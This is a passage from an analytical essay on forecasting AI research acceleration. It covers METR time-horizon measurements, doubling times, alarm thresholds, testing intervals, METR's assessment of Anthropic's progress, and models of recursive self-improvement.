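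An earlier review took about as long. METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, 10 to 14 weeks after the report appeared. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR relied partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, too late to inform a decision about releasing it.

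The earlier example had a time horizon of 16 hours and a threshold of 167 hours, 3.4 doublings away. Suppose that judging and publishing the result takes 3.7 months, as in the Anthropic case, and that agreeing on a response takes an assumed three more months.

| Doubling time | Notice at the start | Left after publication | Left after agreeing on a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23.7 months | 20.0 months | 17.0 months |
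| 3.6 months | 12.2 months | 8.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 1.8 months | 6.1 months | 2.4 months | −0.6 months |

The delays use up just over a quarter of the notice at the slowest pace, but at the fastest pace the model crosses the threshold before anyone has agreed what to do.

One remedy is to set an alarm well below the threshold. If the delays add up to d months and carrying out the response takes another a months, then

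alarm level = H1/2^((d + a)/D)

where H1 is the threshold and D is the doubling time. With 6.7 months of delays and six months to carry out the response, the alarm has to go off at 14.5 hours if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but at only 75 minutes if it doubles every 1.8 months. An alarm that low would produce many false alarms if progress then slowed, and people would have to act on weaker evidence.

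Outsiders also lose the time between a model's first use inside a company and its release. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace. A sustained acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models to the chart.

### Testing intervals

A developer can test its models at fixed dates or whenever they have improved by a set amount. Early safety frameworks combined the two. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

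If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as METR assumed in its simpler forecasting model, a fourfold increase takes 6.5 months and a sixfold increase 8.4 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, these intervals halve, but a six-month calendar interval stays the same. With tests every six months, the time horizon grows 3.2-fold between tests if it doubles every 3.6 months, and tenfold if it doubles every 1.8 months.

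Intervals based on computing power have a different weakness, which is that effective compute is hard to measure. Raw computing power is easier to count, but in METR's model it grows only 2.6-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes over 17 months. A developer that counted only raw computing power would miss most of the gains from better algorithms.

Anthropic's July 2026 framework also has a threshold based on the pace of progress itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will meet it when two conditions hold:

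- The company observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The word "expects" lets Anthropic act on a forecast. If it waits to observe the doubling, it will probably be late, since Ho and colleagues' method typically needed two to three months of new data to detect one. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report, published the same week, that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

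### Gains after training

A test result can also go out of date without any new pretraining, because better prompts, better tools and further training can make a finished model more capable. A sudden twofold gain in the time horizon shortens the notice by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months in the example, and a fourfold gain shortens it by 7.2 months.

The size of such gains varies widely. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) infers that two of the unreleased Anthropic models on METR's chart are different versions of the same pretrained models as two public ones, because their dates match. The versions differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. By contrast, better software alone took GPT-6 Astra from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

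Using more computing power while a model runs has a similar effect, as Jones found with search in Hex. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. The figure is very rough, but it means tests with an ordinary amount of computing power may underestimate what a model can do inside the company that built it.

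An evaluator can allow for this by using the best available tools and a large budget, then adding a margin for later improvements. In the example, if the evaluator ignores a possible fourfold gain, the 5.5 months left after agreeing on a response become a shortfall of 1.7 months.

### When the tests run out

METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, and the example's alarm level of 14.5 hours is just below that limit. Even below the limit, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model has reached the alarm level. Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 12 hours with a range of 5.3 to 66, so the true horizon could be well below the alarm level or more than four times as high.

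If evaluators wait until the whole range is above 14.5 hours, the central estimate has to reach about 33 hours, assuming the lower end stays proportional to it. That takes another 4.2 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If they act on the central estimate instead, they save that time but raise more false alarms. A sensible compromise is to take easy, reversible precautions as soon as the upper end of the range crosses the alarm level and to require more evidence for burdensome ones.

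Testing also takes staff time. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but infrastructure failures, faulty tasks and human checks for cheating stretch this to weeks. Unreleased models also need special access controls. METR's limited capacity partly explains why several 2026 models had no published time horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues say that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even after they added longer tasks in November. An alternative is to measure how AI changes the speed of research. This avoids the problem of saturated tasks, but outsiders need the AI company's cooperation to do it.

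### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR attempted such a measurement in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

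The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

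If a speed-up shortens the example's 3.6-month doubling time by the same factor, a speed-up of 1.3 leaves 2.7 months to act after the delays. With a speed-up of three, people would not agree on a response until 2.6 months after the crossing. METR's range includes both cases.

METR says its 80% estimate for AI's share of the acceleration is substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

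Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

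One rival explanation doesn't involve help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's change could be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later. In dprkay's mixed account, a jump with the Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep together fit the chart quite well.

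These accounts imply different amounts of warning. If reasoning training caused a single speed-up, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level, whereas if AI is increasingly doing the research, the pace should keep rising. The curve alone can't show which account is right, because there is only about a year of data since the change, and METR's best evidence for AI's role is in the redacted material.

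Cotra calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Suppose growth in training compute normally accounts for a third to a half of progress and better algorithms for the rest. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, improving algorithms three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises it to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

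Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per day implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed, and the argument assumes that the code was as good as before. Under Cotra's assumptions, a doubling of output would speed up overall progress by only 20–30%. A company's daily work can therefore change dramatically well before the capability curve bends noticeably, so data on that work could give earlier warning than the curve.

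### Google DeepMind's different account

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

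*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help mainly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. But an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, and DeepMind's index counts against the idea that every leading developer had doubled its pace by October.

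### Shorter timelines or an accelerating loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed.

The second conclusion requires a feedback loop with three links. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce more capable AI. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The doubling at Anthropic also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would quickly cancel out any extra labour. A shortage could still appear later, and he changed his view of the third link only slightly.

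*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) turns the feedback question into two measurable conditions. Efficiency is how much automated research a given amount of computing power can do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power must be spread over more and more tasks.

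For each condition, Tadepalli estimates a return, which is the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. That quantity is the supply of automated labour for the efficiency condition, and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research for the capability condition. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval |
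|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The smaller return sets the long-run pace. If it is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research effort eventually raises the growth rate by about 5%, and technology in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 32% if the return is 0.45, the bottom of the efficiency interval. Values on both sides of 1 fit existing data, so growth could keep accelerating or slow down. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. His model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could make acceleration less likely.

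Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without an accelerating loop. A one-off speedup of that size would cut the example's 12 months of notice to between four and six months. Policymakers can therefore conclude that a six-month decision process is too slow without first settling the debate about runaway growth.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

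The notice may be longer than these figures suggest if a threshold depends on real work rather than benchmarks. Naam reconstructs a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

OpenAI's own results show longer time horizons at lower reliability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. A logistic curve that fits both this result and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. If the example starts from two hours instead of 16, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, notice of the 167-hour threshold increases from 12 months to about 23. The calculation is rough because the two results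 may not cover the same tasks or models.

The same curve helps explain a claim that seems to contradict Naam's figures. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On the fitted curve, an agent would complete about a fifth of tasks that take 24 working hours. Such an agent can do some very long tasks but fails too often to work unsupervised.

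Performance also depends on the kind of work. By Udinmwen's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). An average across these tasks may therefore be of little use for predicting when AI will do any one of them reliably.

Naam's ratios have several weaknesses. He estimates time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and one criticism he lists is that some tasks may be impossible. If one internal task in ten were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the fitted curve, that would cut the measured 80% horizon to less than a third of its value, even though the agent was just as capable. His comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similarly detailed data and may be ahead of the other two.

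Models did badly on judgement in METR's November tests, which is another reason to expect more time. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Anthropic likewise says its model Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals.

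These weaknesses could add considerable time if a threshold requires AI to run research without people, but they are less reassuring about thresholds that AI can cross with human help. METR's May review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By November, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, with people still setting the goals.
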